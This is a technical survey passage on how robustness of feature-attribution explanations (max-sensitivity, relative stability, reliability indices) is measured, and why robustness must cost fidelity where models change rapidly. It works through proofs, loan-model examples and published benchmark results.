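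In tabular data, random noise often produces impossible inputs, such as an applicant with 2.1 late payments. In *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?*, Vascotto, Rodriguez and colleagues (2024) therefore generate neighbours that resemble the observed data, and average over them instead of taking the maximum. They expect explanations to be more robust to these neighbours than to random ones, and require any good robustness measure to show this. Realistic neighbours do show what real users will experience, but the requirement seems too strong, because an explainer could be less stable among them and a measure should be able to reveal that.

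On medical images, the choice of perturbation can affect which explainer looks best. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Explainable AI in Medical Image Recognition*, Repetto, Maljkovic and colleagues tested ten explainers on three datasets. They used everyday defects (speckle noise, JPEG compression and reduced contrast) and also ran a deliberate search that kept the predicted class fixed. A clear group of robust explainers emerged under the search, but not under everyday defects. With those defects, some explainers kept highlighting the same regions, while others kept individual pixel values more consistent.

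### Neighbours that change the prediction

The definition of max-sensitivity includes neighbours whose prediction differs from that of the original input. Captum includes them too, because it never checks the prediction. If the user asked why the model predicted "dog", Captum explains the "dog" score at every neighbour, even those the model labels "cat".

One can instead discard neighbours that change the prediction, which can only lower an input's score. Quantus has an option, off by default, that gives the whole input no score if a perturbation changes its prediction. A Quantus tutorial shows the effect on average sensitivity, using integrated gradients on 32 photographs with 20 draws each. It prints scores for 20 of the photographs, and eight of those lose their score when the option is on.

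Discarding the photographs on which the model was unstable raises the average from 0.0064 to 0.0074, because most of them had low scores. With so few photographs, the rise may be chance, but it shows that this option doesn't necessarily make an explainer look more robust. More draws give each photograph more chances to be discarded, so the number of draws also affects which inputs the average includes.

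### Noise from the explainer itself

In *S-LIME*, Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021) measured how much LIME's random sampling alone changes its attributions. They trained a random forest of 500 trees to classify breast tumours from 30 features. They then ran LIME 100 times on one patient, using 1,000 altered copies of that patient's data per run, and recorded the top five features each time. Only three features were in the top five in every run.

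They found more noise in LIME's explanations of a network that predicts sepsis from 24 hourly readings of 25 variables, treated as 600 features. They compared the top five features from 20 runs on the same patient using the Jaccard index, which is the number of features two lists share divided by the number that appear in either. The index averaged 0.26 for one patient and 0.18 for another. Two lists of five that share two features would score 0.25.

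Max-sensitivity counts random noise in the explainer as a response to a change in the input. The noise also reverses the bias of random sampling, so that the estimate tends to be too high instead of too low. For example, an explainer that ignores the input and returns the same list every time has a max-sensitivity of 0. If each run adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to one entry, the unscaled score averages about 0.24 with 10 draws, 0.31 with 50 and 0.36 with 200, because more draws give the noise more chances to produce a large difference.

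A simple control is to run the explainer repeatedly on the unchanged input, as many times as there are neighbours, and compute the score as usual. If LIME scores 0.9 on neighbours and 0.8 on the unchanged input, most of its apparent sensitivity is noise. Fixing the random seed removes the differences between runs, but it hides instability that users would see.

Adding more altered copies can also reduce the noise. Zhou and colleagues modified LIME to keep adding them until a statistical test distinguishes the leading features or the number of copies reaches a chosen limit. With a limit of 100,000 copies, the Jaccard index for the top five features rose from 0.26 to 1.0 for the first sepsis patient and from 0.18 to 0.78 for the second.

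### What a published score must report

A reader can compare two max-sensitivity scores only if the researchers computed them in the same way. A paper should therefore state:

- the number of neighbours per input, and whether the researchers drew them at random or searched for them
- the radius, the norm and the units of the features after any preprocessing
- the type of noise, and whether the neighbours had to be realistic
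- how the researchers scaled the attributions, whether they took absolute values, and which norm they used for the difference
- whether neighbours with a different prediction counted, and which class the explainer explained there
- the number of test inputs, how many of them the researchers discarded, and whether the final figure is a mean or a median
- for an explainer with random elements, its settings and its score on unchanged inputs

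A paper should report its settings as well as the library it used, because users can override the defaults. If the score comes from random draws, the paper should also give results for two or three sample sizes. If a deterministic explainer's score still rises between 50 and 200 draws, the sample does not yet include the maximum.

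## Why must a robust explanation lose fidelity where the model changes rapidly?

Even if a researcher could measure max-sensitivity exactly, a low score would still mean lower fidelity on some models. An attribution that stays the same across a neighbourhood can be accurate throughout it only if the model also behaves the same way throughout it. A model can fail this condition in two ways.

The model's output may jump when its input barely changes. If a lender adds 4 points to the risk score once utilization passes 80 percent, two almost identical applicants, at 79 and 81 percent, get very different scores.

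The gradient may also change sharply while the output barely changes, as when a lender scores applicants by the higher of two risk ratings.

A measure that detects one kind of change can miss the other, so each case needs its own proof. The lender's penalty is flat on both sides of 80 percent, so the gradient for utilization is 0 for both applicants and does not show the jump. With the two ratings, the gradient reverses while the output changes by less than 0.01.

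### When the gradient swings

Take two inputs, x and y, no more than r apart. Let G be the distance between the model's gradients at the two inputs, and let S be the explainer's max-sensitivity at x. The triangle inequality holds that a direct route is never longer than a detour. Here the direct route runs from one gradient to the other, and the detour passes through the two attributions:

‖∇f(y) − ∇f(x)‖ ≤ ‖∇f(y) − Φ(f, y)‖ + ‖Φ(f, y) − Φ(f, x)‖ + ‖Φ(f, x) − ∇f(x)‖

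The left side is G. On the right, the middle term is at most S, and the outer terms are the gradient errors at y and x. Rearranging gives

gradient error at x + gradient error at y ≥ G − S

so at one of the two inputs the gradient error is at least (G − S)/2.

The proof assumes nothing about how the explainer works, so it covers LIME, SHAP and even an arbitrary list of numbers. It holds for any norm, provided the same norm measures all the distances between attributions and gradients. If S is at least as large as G, the bound is zero or negative and does not constrain the error. The inequality quantifies the conflict that Tadesse and colleagues identified by giving the minimum error that a given level of robustness must cause.

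For the two ratings, G is 1.41 at a radius of 0.05. SHAP's max-sensitivity there is about 0.08, so its gradient error must be at least 0.67 for some applicant within range. At (1.00, 0.98), its error is 0.69. Almost all of SHAP's error on this model therefore comes from its robustness, and no other explainer with the same max-sensitivity could do much better at both inputs.

A max-sensitivity estimated from random draws can be too low, which would make the guaranteed error look larger than it is. The proof uses only the change between the attributions at x and y, so a researcher can measure that change directly and use it in place of S. Many published scores come from attributions scaled to length 1. For those scores, the researcher must also scale the gradients to length 1, and the result then limits how accurate the attribution's direction can be.

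### A worked example

The function

f(x) = x + 0.1 sin(50x)

is a straight line with a small, fast ripple. Its gradient is 1 + 5 cos(50x), which ranges between −4 and 6. At x = 0 the gradient is 6. At x = π/50, or about 0.063, it is −4. With a radius of 0.1 the second point is a neighbour of the first, and G is 10. Yet the output at the two points differs by only 0.063.

| Explainer | Max-sensitivity at 0 | Gradient error at 0 | Gradient error at π/50 |
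|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, 1 + 5 cos(50x) | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Half the ripple, 1 + 2.5 cos(50x) | 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Constant 1 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Constant 6 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

In every row the two errors add up to exactly 10 minus the max-sensitivity, so the bound cannot be improved. On this model, each one-unit reduction in an explainer's sensitivity adds at least one unit to the total error at the two points. The constant 1 also has the wrong sign at π/50, where the output falls as x rises.

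A robust explainer can lose fidelity at a neighbour of the input rather than at the input itself. The explainer that always returns 6 is perfectly robust and perfectly accurate at x = 0 but has an error of 10 at π/50, so a researcher who tested it only at x = 0 would see no conflict. In lending, that neighbour could be another applicant, who would receive an explanation that fits somebody else. A test of fidelity must therefore include the neighbours as well as the original input. Max-sensitivity also counts neighbours that no real applicant resembles, where a loss of fidelity affects nobody.

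The unavoidable error also depends on the radius. Within 0.001 of x = 0, the gradient falls only from 6 to 5.994, so an explainer can be almost constant and almost exact. Yeh and colleagues show that the gradient changes by at most L · r within radius r, where L is an upper bound on the size of the model's second derivatives in the neighbourhood. On a smooth model, the unavoidable error is therefore at most L · r/2, which approaches zero as the radius shrinks. ReLU networks have no such bound at the borders between their linear regions, because however small the radius, an input close enough to a border has neighbours with a different gradient.

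### When the output jumps

The gradient is no help with the 80 percent threshold, but completeness is, because it makes the attributions add up to f(x) − f(x′). If the reference input x′ stays the same for both inputs, subtracting one sum from the other gives

(Φ₁(f, y) − Φ₁(f, x)) + … + (Φ_d(f, y) − Φ_d(f, x)) = f(y) − f(x)

The changes in the attributions must add up to the change in the output. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, d numbers with a given sum have a Euclidean length of at least that sum's size divided by √d. So for every neighbour y,

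SENS_MAX ≥ |f(y) − f(x)| / √d

A complete explainer cannot be more robust than this, however it divides the credit.

To see how much the bound demands, take a version of the loan formula in which credit history plays no part and utilization adds its full 4 points above 0.8:

f(x) = 4 · [x₂ > 0.8] + 3x₃ + 2.5x₄

The bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Two applicants differ only in utilization, at 0.79 and 0.81. SHAP attributes 0 to utilization for one and 4 for the other, so the explanation changes by 4. Completeness requires it to change by only 4/√4 = 2. An explainer can reach this minimum by raising all four attributions by 1, but it would then attribute part of the jump in the model's output to credit history, which isn't in the formula. The most robust complete explanation is therefore less accurate than SHAP's about what caused the jump.

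The bound weakens as the number of features grows. If an MNIST classifier's probability for a digit drops from 0.9 to 0.1, a complete attribution over 784 pixels must change by at least 0.8/28, which is less than 0.03. The bound also fails for attributions scaled to length 1. Scaling makes (1, 1) and (3, 3) identical, even though the corresponding outputs differ by 4.

*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) uses the same sum in the opposite direction. It proposes that whoever supplies an explanation should also state how far it can be trusted. For SHAP, that statement includes a region around the input and a tolerance for each feature. If no SHAP value changes by more than its tolerance anywhere in the region, the model's output cannot change by more than the sum of the tolerances. With ten features and a tolerance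 of 0.02 each, the output stays within 0.2 of its original value.

Robustness has some value as evidence about the model, because a constant list of SHAP values is complete only if the output is constant too. Günther and colleagues prove that SHAP values with such a guarantee are formally informative if the region has positive probability and the tolerances are small enough. Without such a guarantee or some assumption about the model, they are not informative.

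Stable SHAP values can still mislead a reader about what a single feature does. Günther and colleagues took a model that predicts heart disease and plotted the SHAP values for age for one patient and the 50 most similar patients. The values appeared stable and rose with age, so a doctor might conclude that the model would predict a higher risk for the same patient at an older age. But when the researchers varied only that patient's age, the predicted risk fell as age increased. The plot showed only one term of the sum that makes up the prediction, and the other terms can depend on age too. For example, the SHAP value for exercise-induced angina ranged from 0.3 to 0.5 among patients who had that symptom.

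The doctor's reading requires each SHAP value to depend almost entirely on its own feature. Günther and colleagues measure this by the variance that remains in a SHAP value once its own feature is known. If that variance averages at most ε for every feature in a region, a sum of one-feature functions approximates the model there with a mean squared error of at most d²ε, where d is the number of features.

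Even a complete explainer's attributions can also change a lot when the output barely changes. On the two-ratings model, with (0, 0) as the reference, integrated gradients gives the attribution (1.00, 0) for the applicant with ratings (1.00, 0.98) and (0, 0.991) for the one with ratings (0.989, 0.991). The outputs differ by 0.009, so completeness requires the attribution to change by at least 0.006, but it changes by 1.41.

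### A theorem about discontinuous models

Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, reach an impossibility result without assuming completeness. They call an explainer locally faithful at x if, for some positive constant c and all inputs x′ near x,

‖Φ(f, x) − Φ(f, x′)‖ ≥ c · |f(x) − f(x′)|

The condition, which also allows other measures of distance, is meant to exclude explainers that ignore the model. Suppose the model is discontinuous at x, so that arbitrarily small changes to the input can move the output by at least some amount η. The attribution must then change by at least c · η under those changes. Max-sensitivity at x therefore stays at c · η or more however small the radius, and the local Lipschitz constant is infinite.

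The proof is short because the result follows almost directly from the definition of faithfulness. An explainer counts as faithful only if its attributions change whenever the output does, which is a questionable standard. For the linear model f(x) = 2x, the gradient is 2 everywhere and describes the model perfectly, but it fails the condition because it never changes. An explainer that always credited the wrong feature with the model's whole output would pass, because its attributions would change with the output.

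The theorem is more convincing for explainers that meet its condition for independent reasons. Exact SHAP values are complete for any model, including one that jumps, so the completeness bound guarantees the condition with c = 1/√d. SHAP explanations of a decision tree must therefore be unstable at any threshold where the output changes. Sengupta and colleagues limit the claim, noting that explanations can still be reliable away from the jumps, and that one can smooth the model or measure stability only there. The theorem doesn't cover ReLU networks, whose outputs are continuous.

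### Fidelity to larger changes

Gradient error concerns very small changes to the input. Infidelity can cover changes of any size, and Yeh and colleagues prove a result about it in an appendix. They define robust infidelity as the highest infidelity at any input within r of x. Their Theorem C.1 compares two quantities. A(x) is the largest change in what the attribution predicts as the input moves within the radius, averaged over the perturbations I:

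A(x) = max E|IᵀΦ(f, y) − IᵀΦ(f, x)|, over all y with ‖y − x‖ ≤ r

B(x) is the corresponding largest change in the output f, and B(x − I) is the same quantity at the perturbed input. The theorem is

robust infidelity ≥ ((A(x) − B(x) − B(x − I)) / 2)²

An explanation that varies much more than the model must be wrong somewhere nearby. The lower bound requires the quantity inside the outer bracket to be positive, a condition the paper omits. Without it, the formula fails for f(x) = x with an attribution of 1. Infidelity is 0 everywhere, but A is 0 and both B terms equal r, so the formula would wrongly give a lower bound of r².

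Theorem C.1 is a warning against too much sensitivity. The conflict in question here is the mirror case, an explanation that varies less than the model. Yeh and colleagues do not state a theorem for it, but the steps of their proof also work with the roles exchanged. Write F(x, I) = f(x) − f(x − I) for the actual fall in output, and let M be the largest average change in that fall within the radius:

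M = max E|F(y, I) − F(x, I)|, over all y with ‖y − x‖ ≤ r

The derivation runs as follows.

1. Choose the neighbour y that gives this maximum.
2. For each perturbation I, go from one actual fall to the other by way of the two predictions. The triangle inequality gives |F(y, I) − F(x, I)| ≤ |F(y, I) − IᵀΦ(f, y)| + |IᵀΦ(f, y) − IᵀΦ(f, x)| + |IᵀΦ(f, x) − F(x, I)|.
3. Average over I. The left side becomes M, and the middle term on the right is at most A. So the mean absolute prediction errors at x and y add up to at least M − A, and one of them is at least (M − A)/2.
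4. Infidelity is a mean squared error, which is never smaller than the square of the mean absolute error. If M is greater than A, it follows that

robust infidelity ≥ ((M − A) / 2)²

Max-sensitivity enters through an inequality that Yeh and colleagues prove for A, with Euclidean length as the measure of change: A is at most E‖I‖ · S, the average size of the perturbation times the max-sensitivity. An explainer with a low S must have a low A, so

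robust infidelity ≥ ((M − E‖I‖ · S) / 2)²

whenever the quantity inside the outer bracket is positive. The same inequality is less helpful for Theorem C.1, because a high S doesn't guarantee a high A. The attribution may change only in directions that I never tests.

The rippled line shows how both results depend on the size of the perturbation. The table compares the actual fall in output with what the gradient and the constant 1 predict.

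| Perturbation | Input | Actual fall | Gradient predicts | Constant 1 predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0 | 0.058 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| 0.01 | π/50 | −0.038 | −0.04 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.974 | 6 | 1 |
| 1 | π/50 | 1.026 | −4 | 1 |

Suppose I is 0.01 or −0.01 with equal probability. Then M is 0.096, and by the mirror bound any constant explanation has an infidelity of at least 0.0023 at one of the two inputs. The constant 1 has exactly that infidelity at both. An infidelity of 0.0023 means an error of 0.048, which is large compared with the actual fall of 0.058 or −0.038.

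With perturbations of 1 or −1, the constant is off by less than 3 percent and the gradient is useless. By Theorem C.1, the gradient's robust infidelity is at least 23, and its infidelity at both inputs is about 25. A robust explanation of this model cannot describe the ripple accurately, but it can describe the overall slope very well, and smoothing methods rely on this difference.

### A change that neither the output nor the gradient reveals

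A model can also change which features it uses without any change in the output or the gradient. *EXSUM* (Zhou, Ribeiro and Shah, 2022), a paper on how people generalise from individual explanations, gives the example of a decision tree that first tests whether the second feature is above 3. Two inputs that differ only in that feature, with values of 2.99 and 3.01, go down different branches. The tree is likely to use different features in each branch, so a correct explainer should give the two inputs different explanations.

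The two branches may still lead to the same output. Suppose the second feature is years in the current job. Below three years, the tree refuses applicants with a short credit history, and from three years on it refuses those with high utilization. Two applicants, at 2.99 and 3.01 years, each have a short credit history and high utilization, so the tree refuses both. The output is 1 and the gradient is 0 for each applicant, so G is 0, completeness requires no change, and neither of the first two bounds shows a conflict.

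Let the perturbation I reset either credit history or utilization, each with probability ½. Resetting credit history reverses the refusal for the applicant at 2.99 years but not for the one at 3.01, and resetting utilization does the opposite. Whichever feature is reset, the actual falls in the model's output differ by 1 between the two applicants, so M is 1. By the mirror bound, any explainer that gives both applicants the same list has an infidelity of at least ¼ for one of them. A list that gives each feature ½ has an infidelity of exactly ¼ for both applicants, while the correct lists, (1, 0) and (0, 1), have an infidelity of 0.

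### Do the two properties come apart in practice?

The bounds apply to models that change rapidly within the chosen radius. Experiments suggest that robustness and fidelity can also diverge for other reasons.

An early example, *Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models* (Akhavan Rahnama, Bütepage and colleagues, 2021), uses models simple enough to supply the correct attribution. In logistic regression, the log odds of a prediction are a constant plus one term per feature, the feature's weight times its value, and these feature terms are the correct attribution. The log odds of naive Bayes, another simple classifier, split up in a similar way. The paper compares the correct terms with LIME, SHAP and local permutation importance, which replaces a feature's value with values from other rows of the data and averages the change in output.

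These are averages over 20 datasets for logistic regression. The paper's tables are inconsistent about whether the similarity in the third column is cosine or Euclidean, but LIME ranked first on both.

| Explainer | Local Lipschitz constant (lower is more robust) | Similarity to correct attribution | Rank correlation with correct attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 2.17 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Local permutation importance | 0.19 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
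| SHAP | 0.17 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

LIME was by far the least robust method but the most accurate by similarity, while SHAP was the most robust and the least accurate on every measure. The order was the same for naive Bayes. Akhavan Rahnama and colleagues concluded that robustness and accuracy are orthogonal and that researchers should study them separately.

The experiment is weaker than the table suggests. The researchers tried only three neighbours per input and created them with noise as large as the features' standard deviation, so the changes were not small. The accuracy results also depended on how they rescaled the data. With a different rescaling, SHAP had the highest rank correlation for logistic regression, at 0.62 against 0.32 for LIME.

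The conflict that the bounds describe does not arise here either, because the log odds of logistic regression have the same gradient everywhere. G is therefore 0, and an explainer could have been both robust and faithful. LIME's instability must have come largely from LIME itself. The study is better evidence that robustness and fidelity are not interchangeable than that improving one must reduce the other.

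Yeh and colleagues' results varied across image datasets. On MNIST, the attribution they fitted to square patches was the most robust and the most faithful, with a max-sensitivity of 0.24 against 0.35 for SHAP. On CIFAR-10, SHAP was slightly more robust, with a max-sensitivity of 0.93 against 0.99 for the fitted attribution. On ImageNet, the fitted attribution had an infidelity of 0.04, compared with 0.25 for the gradient times the image and 0.24 for integrated gradients, but its max-sensitivity of 1.33 was the highest of the explainers tested there.

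Noise may explain part of the ImageNet result, so the result may not come entirely from the sensitivity that fidelity requires on a more complicated model. The researchers fitted each attribution to 20,000 random perturbations. That is plenty for the 784 pixels of a digit but much less adequate for a large photograph, even with its pixels grouped in blocks of four. Two fits to the same photograph could then differ noticeably, and max-sensitivity would include that difference.

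Newer benchmarks also score the same explainers on both fidelity and robustness. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) uses 1,000 images to measure fidelity and 100 of them to measure average sensitivity, which takes more computation. It measures fidelity by adding or deleting an image's pixels in order of their attributions and tracking the model's output, so the attributions affect the score only through their order. If noise changes the attributions but not their order, the explainer becomes less robust while its fidelity score stays the same. The two scores on such a benchmark can therefore diverge for reasons unrelated to the model.

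Sengupta and colleagues included deliberately empty explainers in a test of usefulness, which is related to fidelity but not the same. For each explainer, they measured how much the attribution changed on average under small random noise. They also measured how well its top-ranked features predicted the target, using R², the share of the target's variation that a prediction accounts for.

| Explainer | Average change under noise | R² from top-ranked features |
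|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.136 | 0.869 |
| Same average attribution for every input | 0.000 | 0.228 |
| Constant | 0.000 | −0.0002 |

The two explainers that never changed were perfectly stable, but the constant was no better than always predicting the mean. In another comparison in the same paper, the more stable methods were also more useful. Sengupta and colleagues ranked seven methods, none of which returned a constant, by their stability on a small simulated model and by the R² of their top features in forecasting Norwegian electricity demand. The two rankings were identical, from integrated gradients (0.99 for stability, 0.72 for R²) down to random attributions (0.75 and 0.10).

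## Can a robustness metric allow for changes in the model itself?

Max-sensitivity penalizes any change in an explanation, even one needed to describe the model accurately. A fairer score would compare the change in the explanation with the change in the model. Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022) proposed three scores based on this principle in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*. They objected that the local Lipschitz constant assumes that models behave alike at similar inputs, and argued that a model's explanation should differ where its behaviour does.

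They illustrate this with a small neural network trained on a toy dataset of two classes. The network predicted the same class for a test point and all its sampled neighbours. For some neighbours, however, the values inside the network were far from those of the test point and resembled those of the other class.

### Three ratios

Each score takes the relative change in the attribution and divides it by a different quantity:

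relative input stability = max ‖(Φ(f, y) − Φ(f, x)) / Φ(f, x)‖ / ‖(y − x) / x‖

relative representation stability = max ‖(Φ(f, y) − Φ(f, x)) / Φ(f, x)‖ / ‖(h(y) − h(x)) / h(x)‖

relative output stability = max ‖(Φ(f, y) − Φ(f, x)) / Φ(f, x)‖ / ‖g(y) − g(x)‖

Here h(x) is the list of values in one hidden layer of the network, and g(x) is the list of logits, the model's raw scores before it converts them into probabilities. The maximum runs over neighbours y with the same predicted class as x. A small constant replaces any denominator that falls below it, to prevent division by zero. Despite the names, a lower score means a more stable explanation.

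Read literally, the formulas divide vectors entry by entry. An attribution that moves from (4, 0.1) to (4, 0.2) has then changed by 100 percent, even though the feature responsible hardly matters. Dividing by the length of the whole attribution instead gives a change of 2.5 percent. The paper's proofs require this second reading, and the examples below use it.

The choice of denominator matters for the lender that adds 4 points to the risk score above 80 percent utilization. Suppose it refuses two applicants who differ only in utilization, at 79 and 81 percent. SHAP's attribution moves from (0, 0, 3, 2.5) to (0, 4, 3, 2.5), a relative change of 1.02. The inputs differ by about 1 percent, so the input ratio is about 97. For applicants at 79.9 and 80.1 percent, the input ratio is about 977, and it keeps growing as the two get closer on either side of the threshold. The output ratio is 0.26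 for both pairs because the risk score itself jumps by 4 points.

Relative input stability therefore does not allow for changes in the model. It is close to a Lipschitz constant computed from percentage changes. Relative output stability does allow for a jump in the output, but it uses the absolute change in the logits, so it depends on their scale. Multiplying every logit by 10 divides the score by 10, even though the predicted classes and the relative changes in the gradient stay the same.

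The representation version is meant for a model that computes the same output in a different way, for example by activating different neurons. It requires access to the network's internals and a choice of layer. A hidden layer can also contain values that have no effect on later layers. If those values change, the denominator grows and the score falls, although the model's behaviour is the same.

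All three scores leave out neighbours with a different predicted class, where the model's behaviour changes most visibly. *T-Explainer* (2024), which uses the input and output versions to test a new explainer, warns that the original implementations may ignore inputs near the decision boundary. It also notes that the scores have no ideal value.

### What the experiments found

Agarwal and colleagues tested six explainers and a random baseline on three datasets: German credit records, the COMPAS data on defendants, and a census dataset for predicting income. On each dataset they trained a logistic regression and a network with one hidden layer of 100 units. They then sampled 100 test inputs and generated 50 neighbours of each by adding Gaussian noise to continuous features and occasionally redrawing binary ones.

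No explainer was completely stable. SmoothGrad outperformed the other methods on the representation and output versions by an average of 12.7 percent. The researchers also proved that relative input stability is at most a constant times relative representation stability, where the constant depends on how fast the hidden layer can change. In the experiments, this upper limit was on average 233 percent above the measured score, or more than three times as large, though the researchers call it tight.

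SmoothGrad's lead did not survive a larger test by an overlapping team. Agarwal, Ley and colleagues (2022), in *OpenXAI*, a benchmark of explainers, scored 1,000 test inputs per dataset. These are the results for logistic regression on the German credit data, on a logarithmic scale:

| Explainer | Relative input stability | Relative output stability |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | −0.78 | −1.20 |
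| Gradient | −0.01 | −0.21 |
| Gradient times input | 0.47 | 3.10 |
| SmoothGrad | 8.87 | 10.71 |
| LIME | 9.59 | 11.34 |
| SHAP | 10.01 | 13.88 |
| Random attributions | 12.84 | 14.78 |

The explainers in the top three rows are deterministic, and those in the other four use random draws. The gap between the two groups suggests that the ratios mostly reflect noise in the explainer, magnified by dividing by a very small change. The model can hardly be the cause, since the gradient of a logistic regression points in the same direction everywhere. SmoothGrad also ranked the features perfectly, or almost perfectly, on the logistic regressions with full results in the paper. The earlier paper had ranked SmoothGrad first on logistic regression too, at least for the income data, so the difference between the two papers' results probably comes from the settings.

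The relative scores share the main weakness of the older robustness measures in Quantus, even though the benchmark says they supersede those measures, which it calls "somewhat outdated".

### Too much change raises the score, too little never does

The rippled line f(x) = x + 0.1 sin(50x) shows this weakness. Its gradient falls from 6 at x = 0 to −4 at x = π/50, a relative change of 10/6, or about 1.67, while the output changes by about 0.063. If both inputs get the same predicted class, the output ratio for the exact gradient is 1.67/0.063, or about 26.5. An explainer that returns 1 for every input has a ratio of 0, the best possible, because its explanation never changes.

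The exact gradient scores even worse when the maximum is taken over the whole neighbourhood. At x = 0.082 the ripple brings the output back to its starting value of 0, while the gradient is about −1.9. The attribution has changed by 131 percent but the output has not changed, so only the small constant in the denominator keeps the ratio finite. The score is about 1,300 with a constant of 0.001 and about 13,000 with a constant of 0.0001.

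Changing the denominator cannot solve this problem. If the attribution never changes, the numerator is 0 whether the model is flat, rippled or discontinuous. The ratios limit how much an explanation may change for a given change in the model, but they set no minimum.

### Do the prediction and the explanation break down together?

An earlier test does count too little change as a failure. Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2020), in *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales*, studied language models that give an answer together with a written reason for it. They added increasing amounts of random noise to the numbers that represent the input words and checked at each level whether the answer and the reason were stable. The model passed if both were stable or both were unstable. If only one was stable, they concluded that the model could not be producing the two by strongly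 connected mechanisms.

They tested T5, a 220-million-parameter model, on common-sense questions and on judging whether one sentence follows from another. They scored the reasons by how much more accurately a model picked the correct answer when given the reason as well as the question.

One question was what people are trying to do when they eat a hamburger with friends. Up to a noise variance of 15, T5 answered "have fun" and gave a sensible reason, although the wording varied. At 20, it produced fragments of the question instead. Across all the questions, accuracy fell most steeply between 15 and 20, and the quality of the reasons was lowest at 20. Results on the other datasets were similar, so T5 passed.

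A fixed explanation would fail this test because it would stay the same after the answers had collapsed. Wiegreffe and colleagues regard passing as necessary but not sufficient for a faithful explanation, and the hamburger example shows why. Enough noise stops the model from writing sentences, which ruins both the answer and the explanation whether or not they are connected.

The comparison also works poorly for feature attributions, which it was not designed for. On the two-ratings model, the gradient can reverse while the score barely changes, so the correct explanation would fail the comparison.

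A metric can avoid guessing how much the model has changed by using only input changes whose effect is known exactly. *Evaluating the Robustness of Interpretability Methods through Explanation Invariance and Equivariance* (2023) uses symmetries, which are input changes that leave the model's output the same by design. In the loan formula 4x₁x₂ + 3x₃ + 2.5x₄, for instance, swapping credit history and utilization doesn't change the risk score. For an applicant with values of 1 and 0.5 on these features, the gradients are 2 and 4. After the swap they are 4 and 2, so the attributions have moved with the features.

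An explainer that always attributes everything to credit history fails this check, while one that always gives the two features equal attributions passes. In the paper's tests across six datasets and 12 explainers, some methods, including a sampled variant of SHAP, consistently violated the model's symmetries. But the approach needs a model with a known symmetry, which a credit model trained on real data will rarely have.

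### An index of reliability

The Explanation Reliability Index of Sengupta and colleagues covers more kinds of change than the relative scores do. For each kind, they measure the drift Δ, the average distance between the attributions before and after the change, and convert it into a score between 0 and 1:

ERI = 1 / (1 + Δ)

A drift of 0 gives a score of 1, and a drift of 1 gives 0.5. The index has separate forms for input noise, duplicated features, successive versions of the model, shifts in the data, and consecutive steps in a time series.

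The version for successive models comes closest to addressing changes in the model, but its formula contains only the two attributions. If a lender retrains its model and the new one stops using credit history, an accurate explanation has to change, which lowers its score. Sengupta and colleagues intend the index for small updates that preserve performance, but equally accurate models can rely on different features.

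A constant explanation has no drift of any kind, so it scores 1 on every version. The researchers recommend reporting the lowest score along with the average across versions, so that a good average cannot hide a serious failure, but both are 1 for a constant explanation.

On the time-series version of the index, the constant in Sengupta and colleagues' usefulness test scored 1, while the far more informative gradient times input scored 0.21. They acknowledge the problem and advise pairing the index with a test of usefulness. But they also call reliability a necessary condition for a useful explanation, which is hard to reconcile with a useful explainer scoring 0.21.

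The published scores warrant some caution. MCIR, an explainer from the team's earlier work, has zero drift throughout. In a note to the results, the team attributes this to how MCIR is constructed. The results also list a drift of −0.29 for SHAP, which is impossible because drift is an average distance and cannot be negative.

### Leaving the input alone

Repeated runs on the same input isolate the explainer's own noise. *T-Explainer* scores how much the attributions vary between such runs. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (Conti, Parafita and Brando, 2026) uses them to find how much of a feature ranking one can trust.

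One method runs the explainer 50 times on one input to estimate the distribution of each feature's attribution. The separability of two features is 1 minus the ratio of the overlap between their distributions to the total area the two cover. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. An explanation is k-stable if k is the largest number of top-ranked features in which every pair has a separability above a chosen threshold, here 0.9.

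If the attributions are normally distributed with the same standard deviation, this threshold requires their averages to be about 2.7 standard deviations apart. For the refused loan applicant, the gradient is 3 for delinquency and 2.5 for inquiries, so a noisy estimate of the gradient could separate them only if its standard deviation were below 0.19.

On random forests, SHAP's k was at least as high as LIME's for every tested input in two datasets, and for 74 and 96 percent of inputs in the other two. In the first two datasets SHAP used enough samples to return practically the same numbers on every run, which gave it the maximum separability.

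The measure does not count a justified response to a changed input as instability, but it cannot show whether the explanation is right. Conti and colleagues point out that an explainer returning arbitrary, distinct constants can reach the maximum. For the loan formula, the exact gradient is (4, 4, 3, 2.5), which has a k of only 1 because the first two features are tied. The made-up list (4, 3, 2, 1), returned for every applicant, has a k of 4.

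### Adding fidelity to the score

If robustness alone rewards a constant, an obvious remedy is to add a term for fidelity. Ralinirina, Ralaivao and colleagues (2026), in *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI*, define a trust score as a weighted sum:

T = αR + βF, with α + β = 1

Both weights are 0.5 by default. The robustness term R is 1 minus the average divergence between the input's attribution and those of noisy copies of the input, with each attribution scaled to add up to 1. An explanation that never changes therefore has an R of 1 and starts with α points, whatever it contains.

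A constant explanation with a robustness of 1 and a fidelity of 0 would have a trust score of 0.5 under equal weights. An explainer with a robustness of 0.3 and a fidelity of 0.6 would rank lower, at 0.45, even if all of its instability came from changes in the model itself. Ralinirina and colleagues suggest a larger α, the weight on robustness, when the audience is not technical. At α = 0.7, the constant explanation would score 0.7.

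Multiplying the two terms would reduce the empty explanation's score to 0, but it would still lower the score of a faithful explanation that changes because the model does.

The researchers tried the audit on models that predict malnutrition levels in Madagascar from 253 records with 83 features. One model, built with the decision-tree method XGBoost, was so confident that SHAP gave every feature an attribution of zero for some inputs. The divergence is undefined for all-zero lists, so the researchers added a tiny number to each entry, which makes those lists uniform. The divergence between two uniform lists is zero, so two all-zero explanations count as perfectly robust.

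| Explainer on XGBoost | Robustness | Fidelity | Trust score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.978 | 0.620 | 0.799 |
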